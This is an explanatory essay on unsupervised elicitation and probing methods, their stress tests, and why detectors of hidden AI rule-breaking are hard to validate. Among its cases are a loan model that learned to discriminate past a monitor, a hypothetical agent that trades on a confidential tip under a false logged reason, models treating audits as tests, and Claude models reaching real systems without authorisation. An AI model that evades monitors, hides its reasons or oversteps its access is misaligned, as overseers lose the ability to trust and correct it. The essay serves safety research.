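The experiments simulate a user who has a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of a hard task, and labelled examples of a much easier one. During training, the methods could not use information about distracting features, the mix of labels, or which questions had an answer. The researchers then scored the methods against true labels on a held-out test set.

Canavan and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the tests with distracting features and unbalanced GSM8K data, the 70-billion-parameter version for the questions without answers, and both for a test with computer commands. In every test, the models judged statements without first writing out any reasoning.

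| Method | What it learns from | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt, random probe | Nothing | Baseline |
| Prompt with random labels | Unlabelled examples of the task | Baseline |
| Bootstrapping, CCS, PCA | Unlabelled examples of the task | Unsupervised |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled number comparisons | Easy-to-hard |
| Mixed probe | Unlabelled examples and labelled number comparisons | Possible remedy |
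| Ensembles of probes | Unlabelled examples, in some versions also labelled number comparisons | Possible remedy |
| Prompt or probe with true labels | Labelled examples of the task | Upper limit |

This list includes bootstrapping instead of ICM because bootstrapping had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. That comparison used the standard datasets, so ICM might lose more or less performance than bootstrapping on harder ones.

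### A professor's opinion

In the first set of experiments, the model saw a GSM8K problem with two solutions, one right and one wrong, and had to judge the claim that the first was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues then added a feature unrelated to which solution was right.

To test for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with people regardless of the facts, the researchers stated in the prompt that a professor had given a particular answer. This answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In separate experiments, they changed the punctuation of one solution, for example by replacing full stops with exclamation marks, or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

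The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and altering the tense changed it by at most 2.

A drop of 10 points can mean that the method followed the professor's opinion on a large share of the answers. The professor is right half the time, so a method that always agreed with the professor would be 50% accurate. If a method that is normally 80% accurate agreed with the professor in a random third of cases and judged the rest as before, its accuracy would fall to 70% (two thirds of 80% plus one third of 50%).

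Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense, so unsupervised methods are more likely to find it. This is plausible, but they inferred which features are more prominent from the same drops in accuracy that prominence is supposed to explain.

Another possible explanation is that the probe reads the model's best estimate accurately, but the estimate is wrong because the prompt contains bad evidence. Outside this dataset, a professor's answer to a school arithmetic problem is good evidence. A small model that judges solutions with 70% accuracy would do better to trust a professor who is right 95% of the time. This would also explain why exclamation marks, which are not evidence of anything, reduced accuracy much less. Under either explanation, the user gets less accurate answers.

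### Asking about facts and getting politics

The next two datasets already contain competing features. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In the experiments, each statement had two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political stance.

When Canavan and colleagues asked in the prompt whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. The answers still matched the political labels better when the researchers asked whether the statement was factually correct, except with ensembles of PCA probes.

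The model may not have known many of the facts. A model with 8 billion parameters could easily lack the information needed to check a senator's claim about a budget, and political leaning might then be the strongest pattern left in its activations. Even so, a user who asked for a fact-check would have received claims sorted by party instead.

Unsupervised training cannot be the whole cause, because the zero-shot prompt and the easy-to-hard probe also followed political leaning. The prompt doesn't use the training statements, and the probe learns only from number comparisons. Perhaps the model represents statements from one side of politics as more correct, in which case even a probe that accurately reads that representation would pick up political leaning.

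The result was similar on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites, but with a different exception. The researchers asked the model either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. When they asked about sexual explicitness, the answers from every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

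The PCA ensembles avoided the wrong feature on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and bootstrapping did the opposite. A user with a new task and no labels would have no obvious way to choose between the two methods.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Anyone looking for rare failures will collect mostly examples without failures. To see how much this imbalance matters, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100% and measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

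CCS and PCA should perform poorly when the solutions are all correct or all incorrect, because subtracting each group's average should then remove information about truth along with information about the final word.

The results supported only half of this prediction. Probes trained only on right solutions did significantly worse than those trained on balanced data, but probes trained only on wrong solutions did about as well or better. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it.

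One possible explanation is that the model represents many wrong solutions as correct. The subtraction removes whatever the training examples' activations have in common. Those activations depend on which solutions the model represents as correct, which may differ from the true labels.

Suppose the model represents 95% of right solutions as correct, but also half of the wrong ones, because they look plausible. Give each solution a score of 1 if the model represents it as correct and −1 if not. A probe can learn only from the variation in these scores that remains after the subtraction:

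| Training set | Share represented as correct | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Only right solutions | 95% | 0.19 |
| Half right, half wrong | 72.5% | 0.80 |
| Only wrong solutions | 50% | 1.00 |

With these invented numbers, variance is highest for the set of wrong solutions and lowest for the set of right ones, which matches the results. This explanation is untested. If it is correct, training on wrong solutions should stop working for a stronger model that accepts only 5% of them, because the variance would then be 0.19 for both sets.

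Even without an explanation, the result shows that we can't reliably predict when a method will fail from an argument about how it works. The result is also less reassuring than it looks, because if an AI system usually does its work correctly, most of the examples available for training will be correct, and that is the imbalance that hurt the probes.

### Safe and malicious commands

Another test was closer to how people might use these methods for safety. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, either safe or malicious, and the model had to judge whether it was suspicious. The data contained 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and test sets.

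Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. At 99% and 100%, only the easy-to-hard probe with the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87. This probe is not trained on any commands, so the balance of safe and unsafe commands cannot affect it.

A probe trained to tell whether one number is larger than another can rank commands surprisingly well, but the same procedure reached only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. CCS reached 0.75 on that model with balanced training data, so the model's activations contained more useful information than the easy-to-hard probe extracted.

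A detector with these AUROC values would be weak. Suppose the suspicion scores for safe and malicious sequences follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the user can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector would then catch about 23% of malicious sequences at an AUROC of 0.87, about 9% at 0.75, and about 4% at 0.67.

Other research suggests that the easy-to-hard probe's success may not extend to other tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and on arithmetic, then applied them to other kinds of statement. Probes trained on simple facts worked well on other simple facts, and those trained on arithmetic often did too when the prompt included instructions. But results on harder factual tasks, some of which involved lists of cities, stayed poor with all five kinds of prompt. A probe trained directly on one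 of these harder tasks had an AUROC of about 1.0, so the activations contained the answer, but probes trained on easier examples did not detect it.

The reason for the weak results on commands is unclear. In a blog post about their work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute the low scores on balanced data to "some salient non-truth features like answer length". But they state in their paper's appendix that safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths.

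The two statements can both be true. Lengths may vary widely among safe sequences and just as widely among malicious ones. An unsupervised method could then separate long sequences from short ones without identifying which were malicious. But if all the sequences were about equally long, length could not have caused the problem. Neither text describes an experiment that would show whether it did, such as repeating the test on sequences of equal length.

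The appendix also mentions a difference that could have made the task easier. A weaker AI model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. A detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands, and scored all other sequences at random, would have an AUROC of about 0.79. After training on mostly safe data, only the easy-to-hard probe scored higher, at 0.87. There is no evidence that the probe used this difference, but it could have, so its score may not come entirely from recognising malice.

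### Questions without a correct answer

GSM8K problems have correct answers, but in real use some questions will be too ambiguous or too hard for the model. A good method should give an uncertain score for these questions, so that the user knows to disregard it.

Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions that were typically liberal or conservative. GPT-4o mini wrote a question to go with each opinion, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and reworded the opinions so that none contained a claim that could be objectively right or wrong. Correct solutions should get very high truth scores, incorrect solutions should get very low ones, and political opinions should fall in between.

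AUROC on the mathematics problems does not show whether a method is uncertain about politics. The researchers therefore added a measure called relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of truth scores for GSM8K solutions, and P is the set for political opinions. Var is the variance (how spread out the scores are), and μ is the average. The denominator is the variance of a half-and-half mixture of the two sets, so the measure is the share of that variance that comes from differences among the GSM8K scores.

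| Case | Var(G) | Var(P) | Difference in averages | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive about mathematics, uncertain about politics | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Equally spread out on both | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equally spread out, but separated by subject | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| More decisive about politics | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the third row, half of each variance is 2 and a quarter of the squared difference in averages is 4, so the result is 2/(2 + 2 + 4), or 0.25. A method can get a low score either by taking sides on political questions or by giving the two subjects different scores overall.

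Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the political and mathematics scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that the standard deviation is 82% as large for the political scores as for the mathematics scores, so a user would see almost as strong an opinion on gun rights as on arithmetic.

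A probe trained with true labels did well on both measures, so the information was present in the model. But the probe's training data identified the political opinions and gave each a target of 0.5, an advantage that no unsupervised user has.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics because its training loss penalises the uncertainty that the task calls for. A probe that judged every solution perfectly but gave 0.5 to every political opinion would have a loss of 0.25 on each opinion, and so an average loss of 0.125 on an even mixture. A probe that answered "True" to all the mathematics and "False" to all the politics would have a loss of zero.

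Bootstrapping ranked the mathematics solutions well but marked all the liberal opinions as correct. Its prompts contain only examples labelled "True" or "False", in equal numbers, so they never show a third answer. A slight lean towards liberal opinions in the first round could then become a rule that the model applies in the next. The comparison prompts with ground-truth labels avoided this by labelling the opinions "indeterminate".

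CCS's failure may be partly due to the dataset's design. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between arithmetic and politics is unrealistically large and made it easy for some methods to tell the sources apart. In a real collection of research questions, the answerable and unanswerable ones would probably look more alike, which would make them harder to separate by subject but would not fix bootstrapping's overconfidence. The test also does not show how the methods would behave on factual questions whose answers the model does not know, because opinion questions are unanswerable for a different reason.

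### Combining many probes

Canavan and colleagues hoped that two changes would make the methods more robust. One was to combine many probes in an ensemble, because a less prominent feature might correspond to truth even if the model's most prominent feature does not. They used 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or taken from the series of directions that PCA can return.

The consensus version then weights the probes as it adds them to the ensemble one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples. Otherwise it gets a weight of −1, which reverses its answers so that probes pointing in opposite directions don't cancel each other out. This method requires no labels, but probes can agree without being right, since many of them may partly track the same irrelevant feature.

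The other version weights the probes by their performance on the labelled number comparisons:

weight of probe k = exp[(aₖ − 0.5)/0.1] / Σⱼ exp[(aⱼ − 0.5)/0.1]

Here aₖ is the AUROC of probe k on the easy task. Suppose one of 128 probes has an AUROC of 0.9 and all the others have 0.5. The good probe gets about 55 times the weight of any other, but only about 30% of the total weight, because there are 127 others.

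Ensembles of PCA probes gave the best result on LIAR, where they were the only method whose predictions did not follow politics. They did not repeat this success on Civil Comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, the PCA ensemble weighted by the easy task was poor at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

The researchers also tried rescaling the probes so that their scores on the training set all had the same variance. Without this step, the probes with the most widely spread scores have the most influence in the ensemble. But rescaling made the ensembles do worse on GSM8K with the professor's opinion.

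### Adding easy labels

The other change was to combine unsupervised and easy-to-hard training. The ensembles weighted by number comparisons do this, as does the mixed probe, which learns from both the CCS loss and the easy labels.

The mixed probe still tracked politics on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments. With the 70-billion-parameter model and mostly safe commands, its AUROC was at most 0.75, compared with 0.87 for the probe trained on the easy labels alone, so adding the unsupervised loss made the easy-to-hard probe worse here.

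Canavan and colleagues suggest another remedy for unbalanced data, which they did not test. A user could roughly label the training set with a zero-shot prompt, then resample it so that both labels are equally common. They warn that the other difficulties could make this fail. On LIAR, for example, if the prompt labeled statements by political leaning instead of truth, resampling would balance left and right, but true and false statements could still be unbalanced.

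### Removing the distraction before training

The Cluster-Norm method is meant to remove distracting features from the activations before a probe can learn them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) tests it on film reviews with random words added, following Farquhar and colleagues.

Cluster-Norm starts from the same contrast pairs as CCS. It averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels out features that take opposite values in the two statements, including truth. It then clusters pairs with similar averages, subtracts the average "positive" and "negative" activations within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset, and divides by the cluster's standard deviation.

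Suppose "Banana" adds 3 to an activation when the statement contains "positive" and subtracts 3 when it contains "negative". "Shed" does the reverse, and truth adds or subtracts 1. Across the dataset, the effects of the two words average to zero, so the usual subtraction leaves them in place and PCA finds the added word. Within the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" statement has the extra 3. Subtracting the cluster's average removes it and leaves only truth.

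With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, Cluster-Norm raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%, and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained on true labels reached 94%. The method also improved results with five other models. (In the same study, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result in which CCS adopted Alice's errors about companies, even though they tried three models.)

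Cluster-Norm recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to random words in reviews, but when Canavan and colleagues applied it to GSM8K with the professor's opinion, it did not appreciably improve the accuracy of either CCS or PCA. This may be because the professor's opinion doesn't divide the data as neatly as two random words do. "Banana" is the same in every review, but the professor gives a different number for each problem, and the relevant difference is whether that number matches the first or the second solution. Clusters based on overall similarity might instead group the problems by subject or length.

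### Stronger models and fine-tuning

How far these losses apply to current practice is uncertain. Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes but did not fine-tune the models, and the best-known ICM results came from fine-tuning. They also tested only one model family, from 2024. The large difference between the two Llama models on the command test shows that results can change considerably with model size.

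Unsupervised methods could work better or worse on a stronger model. Such a model might represent correctness more prominently because it can solve more of the problems, and it would have less reason to defer to a professor about arithmetic. But it might also represent political views and other people's beliefs in more detail, which would give an unsupervised method more features to mistake for correctness. The experiments also did not include models that deliberately interfere with the methods.

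Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which published the original post, lists work up to July 2026 but no replication of the tests on newer models. The closest later study there is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model's labels to train a stronger one, Qwen3-4B-Base. They compared several established methods, including a form of unsupervised elicitation based on zero-shot predictions, on chat preferences, mathematics and code.

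Each method's score is the share of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels. For example, if the weak model is 60% accurate and the supervised strong model 80%, a method that reaches 64% has closed 20% of the gap. Most of the established methods closed only about 20%. On the older datasets, Shrivastava and colleagues had combined bootstrapping with consistency and closed 91–99% of the gap between an untrained model and one fine-tuned on true labels.

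The two figures have different starting points, so their difference doesn't measure a loss of performance. The newer study also balanced its code examples at every level of difficulty and did not add competing features. It shows that once researchers remove easy shortcuts from the data, established methods can leave most of a gap open, even without the difficulties in the stress tests.

In the same study, AI agents searched for better methods and closed up to 0.97 of the gap on chat preferences. They could submit predictions without limit and see the score each time, so their search relied on true labels. One of their methods used the strong model's zero-shot preferences to correct the weak model's labels, and closed 0.78 of the gap. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with a different set of chat preferences, it improved the result by half a point, which was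 within the noise. They found that the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect a better way of eliciting them might have helped.

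## Why can a detector of rule-breaking that people miss not be checked on its real cases?

Canavan and colleagues could measure how well their methods recognised malicious commands because they knew which commands were malicious. Someone who wants to catch violations that people cannot recognise has no such labels. They can count a detector's alarms but not the violations it misses, so a detector that misses nearly all of them can look much like one that works.

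### A sale that may or may not be a crime

Suppose an AI agent invests a company's spare cash and reads thousands of documents a week. One of them, a confidential message from a supplier, mentions heavy losses it has not yet announced. Three days later the agent sells the company's shares in that supplier and writes in its log that the holding had grown too large. For simplicity, assume the sale is illegal if the message prompted it and legal if the agent would have sold anyway.

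An auditor sees a sale of ordinary size, within the agent's limits, with a sensible reason that may be true, namely that the holding had grown too large. A legal sale and an illegal one leave the same record, but the agent's activations might differ, so someone might want an unsupervised detector here.

The argument that nobody can check such a detector on its real cases has four steps:

1. The detector's purpose is to find violations that people cannot recognise, even when they examine the case.
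2. Recall is the share of those violations that the detector flags, so estimating it takes a sample of them that somebody has correctly identified.
3. People cannot identify them by examining cases, and there is no other source of correct labels.
4. Therefore nobody can directly measure the detector's recall on the violations it is meant for.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises hold only where an expert would examine a violation and still call it ordinary business. Canavan and colleagues write about AI systems breaking the law "in ways humans would not notice". People may fail to notice a violation simply because it is one line in a million, even though an expert who read that line would recognise it at once. Experts could label a sample of such cases, at a cost.

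Even then, a company may be able to get labels by rerunning the AI agent, which it couldn't do with a human trader. It could give the agent the same week's documents 100 times with the supplier's message and 100 times without it. If the agent sold the shares in 80 runs with the message and 10 without, the message probably prompted most of the 80 sales. But someone would first have to suspect that one message out of thousands, and the agent would have to behave in the reruns as it did originally. The test could settle a suspicion about a particular sale, but recall also depends on the sales that nobody suspected.

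### A million actions and 20 hidden violations

Suppose such agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month, 20 of which are hidden violations, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The table compares a good detector with a nearly useless one.

| | Recall of 90% | Recall of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 18 | 1 |
| Violations missed | 2 | 19 |
| Expected false alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
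| Expected flags in total | 1,018 | 1,001 |
| Violations that reviewers confirm | 0 | 0 |

The totals differ by 17 flags. False alarms vary by chance from month to month, with a standard deviation of about 32, so either detector could easily produce 1,018 flags. Reviewers who cannot recognise the violations record every flag as a false alarm. The good detector therefore gets a slightly worse record than the useless one, because its 18 correct flags are counted as errors.

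With 14 months of data, the expected difference grows to about 240 flags, while the standard deviation grows only to about 120. But the company could interpret the extra flags as caught violations only if it knew the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the useless detector's rate were 0.1017% instead of 0.1%, it would produce as many flags as the good one. A small change in the agents' everyday work could shift the rate by more than that.

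Even if the company knew how many flags were correct, it couldn't work out what share of violations the detector caught, because it doesn't know how many took place. Eighteen caught violations would be 90% of 20, but only 5% of 360.

The reviewers' mistakes could also make the detector worse. If the company trains the next version on their verdicts, the 18 correct flags become training examples labelled "harmless", and the new version may learn to ignore the cases that the old one got right.

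### Why false alarms are easier to count

Almost every action in the example is harmless, so the share of all actions that the detector flags is already close to its false-alarm rate. Reviewers who call all 1,018 flags false alarms, including the 18 real violations, would estimate that rate at 0.1018% instead of 0.1%, which is less than 2% too high. But they would count zero caught violations instead of 18.

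Misses are hard to count even for reviewers who can recognise violations. With a recall of 5%, the unflagged actions contain about one violation in every 52,600, and with a recall of 90%, about one in every 500,000. A company with enough money could have that many records read, but reviewers who cannot recognise the violations could read every unflagged record and still find none.

According to Fabien Roger, developers of classifiers built from language models usually measure false alarms and set the threshold to keep them at a tolerable level. They then test whether recall is high enough by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get violations past the classifier. Roger had not seen developers trust the probabilities that models state, and said most of these classifiers are poorly calibrated on data unlike their training data.

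A company could set a threshold for hidden violations in the same way. If its reviewers can check about 1,000 flags per million actions, it can choose the threshold that produces that many, without having to identify any violations. Red-teaming is less helpful because testers can only try attacks that people have thought of. They know that their own attacks are violations, so they can count the ones the detector misses. But a detector that catches 90 out of 100 of these attacks could still catch only 5% of the violations that no reviewer would recognise.

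Tests can also mislead if the model recognises them as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a result that Anthropic reported for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used an automated investigator to examine the model's internal activity in transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge to score the findings. The scores indicated that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema finds the wording of the result confusing, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know whether a model that behaves well in a staged temptation would behave as well in a real one.

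### Deciding what counts as deception

Many of the violations people would miss involve deception, which is hard to label even in an experiment that the researchers designed themselves. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate a detector of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes and reflexes.

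The study of animals provides a scale for classifying deception. A stick insect fools predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. One way to tell a habit from a bluff is to change what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

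Smith and colleagues apply this to a language model that Farquhar and others trained in 2025 to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and another copy of it decided based on the summary. The researchers used artificial data, biased so that training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. The monitor did not catch this, and the deciding copy could still use it.

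Smith and colleagues are unsure whether a detector of strategic deception should flag these summaries. The model might be planning to conceal information, or it might have a reflex to write more critically about some nationalities. They guess that it is a reflex, because the task is so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

Role-play creates a similar problem. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, and a model that plays a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model represents as true, so a statement that contradicts the model's answers elsewhere may be honest in context, just as a model might sincerely accept the professor's wrong answer to a GSM8K problem.

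One workaround is to label false statements instead of deceptive intent. This would fail in the share sale if the holding really had grown too large, because the agent's log would contain no false statement. Another workaround is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. They expect such workarounds to help but not to be enough on their own.

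How much this matters for a detector of rule-breaking depends on the rule. A bank could show that the loan model discriminates by comparing its decisions on otherwise similar applicants, without knowing how the model reached them. In the share sale, whether the agent broke the rule depends on its reason for selling, so the labelling problem applies in full.

### Would a higher risk have shown up?

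The same doubt can apply to an assessment of all of an AI developer's models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk as low in high-stakes settings, up from very low in February. It expected little harm from the misalignment it knew of, and it thought it very unlikely that there was severe, pervasive misalignment it did not know of. It listed as a limitation that some forms of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected.

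In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The reviewers also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

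Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

A made-up example shows why their doubt about the methods matters. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it reports "low" only 10% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the chance of high risk to about 1%. If it reports "low" 70% of the time when the risk is high, the same result reduces that chance only to about 8%. The rate of "low" reports when the risk is high is equivalent to a detector's miss rate, and it is just as hard to measure.

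A model's limited capability is a good reason to think it is safe, but the next model may be more capable. If developers have not learned by then how sensitive their methods are, a second "low" rating will be weaker evidence than the first.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, writes that researchers have no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken people's control over them or take control themselves. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would make badly designed tests and weak inferences easier to spot, but it could not supply labels for violations that no one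 can recognise.

### From silence to catastrophe

Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method may fail silently until it fails catastrophically, but they do not describe how silent failure would lead to catastrophic failure. If a company's agents commit 20 violations a month without a detector, they will still commit 20 with a useless one. If these are all small, the detector could keep failing unnoticed for years without a catastrophe. Investigators could also blame a catastrophe on something else, so that the detector stays in use. The detector itself makes things worse only if it changes what people or AI systems do.

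It might do this by making people more confident. After a year without a confirmed violation, the company might let its agents make larger trades and cut back on other audits. However, reviewers who cannot recognise violations would have confirmed none with either detector in the table, so the clean record does not show which one the company has. If the company then ran ten times as many agents, 20 violations a month would become 200, and each could involve more money. This is conjecture, but a company that built a detector would probably rely on it more as its record lengthened.

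A single error can also affect every use of a shared safeguard. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported on a fault that Anthropic disclosed in the August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking attempts to get help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with its models. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no record of suspicious exchanges to review.

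Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming.

The fault had already lasted about nine months when Anthropic assessed its risks in February 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and that it retroactively downgraded its verdict on known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap. The silent failure therefore left a published safety assessment too optimistic. But the cause was a wrong setting rather than a classifier that had learned the wrong property, and Anthropic could search for harmful exchanges afterwards because it knew what they looked like.

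A detector that has learned the wrong property would repeat its errors. If three people review each case independently and each misses half of the violations, all three will miss the same violation only 12.5% of the time, but three copies of a detector that misses half will all miss the same half.

Using the detector in training could also change the agents. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations, 90 of a kind the detector always catches and 10 of a kind it never catches. The developer penalises the agent for every flag until there are none. Training may have removed the 90 detectable violations, which is a real improvement, although the detector catches none of the remaining 10. Or the agent may have learned to commit all 100 in the way the detector never catches. In both cases, the developer sees the flags fall from 90 to zero.

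The loan experiment shows that this can happen. The penalty removed the mentions of nationality but not the discrimination, and the result stands whether the model was scheming or had picked up a reflex. The researchers had designed the task to reward discrimination, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would have this effect. There is also no comparable evidence that this effect would end in a catastrophe.

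### When violations come to light later

A violation can eventually come to light without the detector if it leaves traces that people can recognise and someone has a reason to look for them. Auditors may find discrepancies, victims may complain, or courts may order companies to hand over documents. Theft from a customer's account usually meets both conditions. Insider dealing is harder to discover, because the people who bought the shares may never learn why they lost money. If a pricing agent illegally overcharges a million customers by a few pence each, perhaps none of them will complain.

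Even a few late discoveries can be informative. Suppose three violations come out in court, and the detector had flagged none of them. If they are typical, a detector with 90% recall would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all three, so the company should stop trusting it. Flagging all three would be weaker evidence that the detector works, because violations that leave traces for a court may also be the easiest to detect. The company can make this check only if it kept the detector's scores or the data to recalculate them.

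Discovery can take a long time even when the violations are easy to recognise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. They happened during cybersecurity tests that the instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

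Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. That incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic discovered the set in August while gathering material to share with METR for an outside review. At the earlier example's rate of 20 violations a month, about 140 would have occurred in that time.

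Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is some evidence that the search works, but with only four cases, a search that catches just 47% of incidents would still find them all about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incident.

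A person who read these transcripts could see that the model had broken into a real system. In the share sale case, a second audit of the same records would probably reach the same wrong conclusion as the first. Discovering the error would take new information, perhaps from a whistleblower or an investigation into the supplier.

Whether a late discovery is good enough depends on the harm. A company can return stolen money and replace a bad detector, even after seven months. But if an AI system has helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, finding out why the detector missed it can only help prevent the next release.

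## Can failure be noticed without any labels?

Without labels, a user can still notice some failures by inspecting a method's output, rerunning the method with different settings, and comparing it with other methods. These checks can expose a method that has broken down or gives unstable answers. But they can easily miss one that consistently answers the wrong question, such as a fact-checker that sorts claims by political leaning, because its answers look as orderly as correct ones.

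### The method's own score

A user can calculate the ICM score or the CCS loss without labels, but a good value is weak evidence of success. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe CCS probes that always answered "Yes" yet reached a loss of about 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for probes that tracked truth. CCS normally rules out such probes by subtracting each group's average. When they do occur, keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would select a useless probe. Gorbett and colleagues filtered out such probes without labels by discarding any run whose answers barely varied between items.

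The same check works when ICM gives nearly every example the same label. If it marks 990 of 1,000 solutions "True" and the user expects about half to be wrong, the labels are clearly bad. But the user needs some idea of the right mix. If 20 of a million actions are violations, a perfect detector labels 99.998% of the actions harmless, and a useless one might label them all harmless.

Label counts may also fail to reveal a drop in accuracy like the one Shrivastava and colleagues saw when they reran ICM on Alpaca. If a dataset contains every comparison in both orders, a consistent set of labels marks one order "True" and the other "False", whether or not the labels are right. The counts would then be the same before and after the drop.

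### Confidence

A method that has become less accurate may also have become less confident. Garg and colleagues use this to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on a labelled benchmark, and 80% of its answers there have confidence above 0.7. If only 65% of its answers on a new task have confidence above 0.7, its estimated accuracy there is 65%. Across various image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

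The estimate assumes that the proportion of answers above the 0.7 cut-off also matches the proportion that are correct on the new task. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the new task has its own correct cut-off, which a user could find only with labels. If a fact-checker sorts claims by politics and is as confident as it was on the benchmark, the estimate stays at 80%, however many claims it gets wrong.

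Confidence can still help reviewers decide which cases to check. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two probes both accepted as true and ranked them by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. Of the least confident 10%, about 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. This ranking helps only if the reviewers can recognise a false claim. The probes were also trained on true labels.

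Gorbett and colleagues also tried flagging claims with unusual activations, an approach that other researchers have tested on models trained to give false answers. It worked well on simple facts, with an AUROC of almost 0.9, but was close to guessing on questions about a passage of text.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

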